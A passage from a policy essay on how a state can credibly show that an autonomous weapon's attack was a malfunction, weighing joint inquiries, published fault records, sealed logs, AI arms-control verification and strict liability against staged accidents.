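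Nobody seriously suggests that Russia wanted to destroy that aircraft, so the claim that it was an accident is probably true. But the payment adds little evidence for that claim, because a large state can afford such sums whether or not it is innocent, and by the time Russia paid, it had good reason to repair its relations with Azerbaijan. A payment made before the victim applied pressure would be somewhat stronger evidence.

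An inquiry is a better test of a malfunction claim if the other side can take part. A government that ordered an attack risks exposure when foreign experts question its officers, while an honest government risks mainly embarrassment. An internal inquiry carries much less risk, so Pakistan had reason to want a joint one after the BrahMos launch.

Ukraine has been quick to apologise and offer information. It apologised to Finland in March 2026 after a drone with an unexploded warhead crashed there, blamed Russian interference and said it was sharing all necessary information (The Straits Times, *Stray Ukrainian drone that fell in Finland had a warhead, police say*). Its defence minister apologised to Estonia by telephone in May (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). In October, Ukraine apologised to Lithuania on the day a drone crashed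 there and damaged a moving car, and again offered information (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*).

These governments support Ukraine and had no reason to think it wanted to attack them, so they would probably have believed it with much less evidence. Rivals are less likely to believe each other, but the cases show that a government at war can admit a failure within a day and offer to explain it.

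A can also publish its failures before anything serious happens. Modern Diplomacy's *Publicizing the Bugs, Malfunctions, Failures, and Locations of Lethal AWS*, an opinion piece by a recent graduate, Zakariya Rahimi, recommends that the United States do this. If Washington had already reported that a weapon sometimes fired by mistake, Beijing would find a later claim of an accident more plausible. A cannot tailor such a record to an incident that has not happened yet. But an attacker would choose the boat with the worst record, so publication helps only if A also fixes the faults or withdraws the boats.

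### Secrecy and the problem of seeing software

Evidence that clears A also shows B something about A's weapons. If A reveals that its boats mistake signal lamps for gunfire, B's sailors can use a lamp to make the boats fire whenever they want. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off. Monitoring requires transparency, which can expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

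Altmann proposes delaying disclosure. States would release the full records months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting, and the sealed code would ensure that the records are unaltered. Rahimi would let a government fix the fault before it publishes, and argues that software is cheaper and quicker to repair than hardware. That is often true, although retraining and retesting a fleet's target recognition could take a long time. Neither proposal helps B's ministers, who have to decide by noon.

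A could instead seal each minute of the log separately and hand over only the two minutes around the burst. B would learn less about the rest of the patrol, but A could leave out the minute in which an order arrived. A better compromise would be to have a neutral expert read the whole log and report only whether it contained an order, if the two governments could agree before the crisis on an expert they both trusted.

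In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes from the nuclear record that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than ones states have already handled. But he was mainly considering AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a few lines of code on a boat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, whereas researchers have no equally conclusive way to read a neural network.

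Cryptography may eventually narrow the gap, because a zero-knowledge proof lets somebody demonstrate a fact about a program without showing the program. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier work with one family of such proofs did not conceal a model's architecture, which developers often regard as highly sensitive. It also reports that nobody has ever used the right to demand "challenge inspections" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A right to see A's log could also go unused if B feared that A would demand to see B's.

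In discussing a joint taxonomy, Colin Kahl raised the more fundamental objection that outsiders can hardly tell which platforms contain AI. This adds to a problem identified by research on past arms control, which found that states struggle to cooperate when they cannot easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology. Inspections would not solve this because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state can change the software after the inspectors leave. They consider devices that would report every change, but warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like cheating.

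His objection is strongest against agreements that limit which weapons a state may have. To check a claim of malfunction, B needs to know only what one boat did on one night, not what software is on all of A's boats, and the frigate's recordings already provide half of the evidence. Despite his objection, Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI and document their processes without sharing code.

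A may be unable to answer B's questions even if it wants to. The Future Society, writing about African arms purchases, says that buyers often cannot independently verify the software functions that shape targeting. If A bought its boats abroad, its engineers might need the manufacturer's help to read their own log. A should secure that help in the purchase contract, because a manufacturer facing blame for two deaths may be slow to provide it.

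Whether rivals will accept any of this depends on how much they fear being deceived. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Two navies that can already track each other's boats may feel less need for sealed logs, even though radar cannot show whether anyone ordered a boat to act as it did.

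### Staged accidents and strict liability

The easier it is for A to have a malfunction excused, the more A gains from staging one. Rahimi replies that states can already make false claims, and that liars lose credibility, which also discourages faked loss-of-control signals. But that deters little if B can never prove the first lie, or if A expects one staged accident to achieve its aim. (A third state could abuse the excuse as well, by forging a notice from A. Kahl proposes agreed ways of verifying text and voices on official channels.)

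Strict liability, the no-fault rule that already applies to damage space objects cause on the ground, is another remedy. A would owe the same amount whether its boat had malfunctioned or followed an order, so it could no longer save money by lying about the cause. A would also have a reason to make its boats safer. If each burst cost $50 million and its fleet averaged 0.6 bursts a year, A would expect to pay $30 million a year, and it would gain from any repair that cut that bill by more than the repair cost.

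But suppose A values the effect of a staged burst, such as frightening B's patrols out of the strait, at $200 million. It would still gain after paying the $50 million. A payment of more than $200 million would deter it, but an honest A would then expect to pay over $120 million a year for accidents and might well refuse to sign. The less reliable the boats are, the harder it is to find a payment that deters staged accidents and that honest owners will accept.

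A rising scale would help against repeated staging. If the payment started at $50 million and doubled with each further incident in the same year, three staged bursts would cost at least $350 million instead of $150 million. An honest A with an average of 0.6 independent accidents a year would expect to pay about $41 million a year instead of $30 million. A single staged burst would still cost $50 million in a year without other incidents.

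Strict liability also gives B a reason to provoke incidents, since it could flash lamps at A's boats and then claim compensation. The space convention deals with this by reducing the owner's liability when the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. A similar exception for the strait would be sensible, but it would bring back the argument about causes that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

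Third states complicate the rule further. If Russian jamming did divert the drone that damaged the car in Lithuania, Ukraine would still have to pay because it owned the drone, and Russia could increase the amount Ukraine owed by diverting more drones. The victim would at least be paid promptly, and the owner could then seek repayment from whoever had interfered, though collecting from an enemy during a war would be difficult.

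The rule would be most useful against small provocations, where the gain is modest and a predictable bill might outweigh it. It would do little against a surprise attack. If A's leaders were using the burst to distract B while their missile ships prepared to fire, they would be risking a war in which they could lose their fleet, and a $50 million claim would not deter them.
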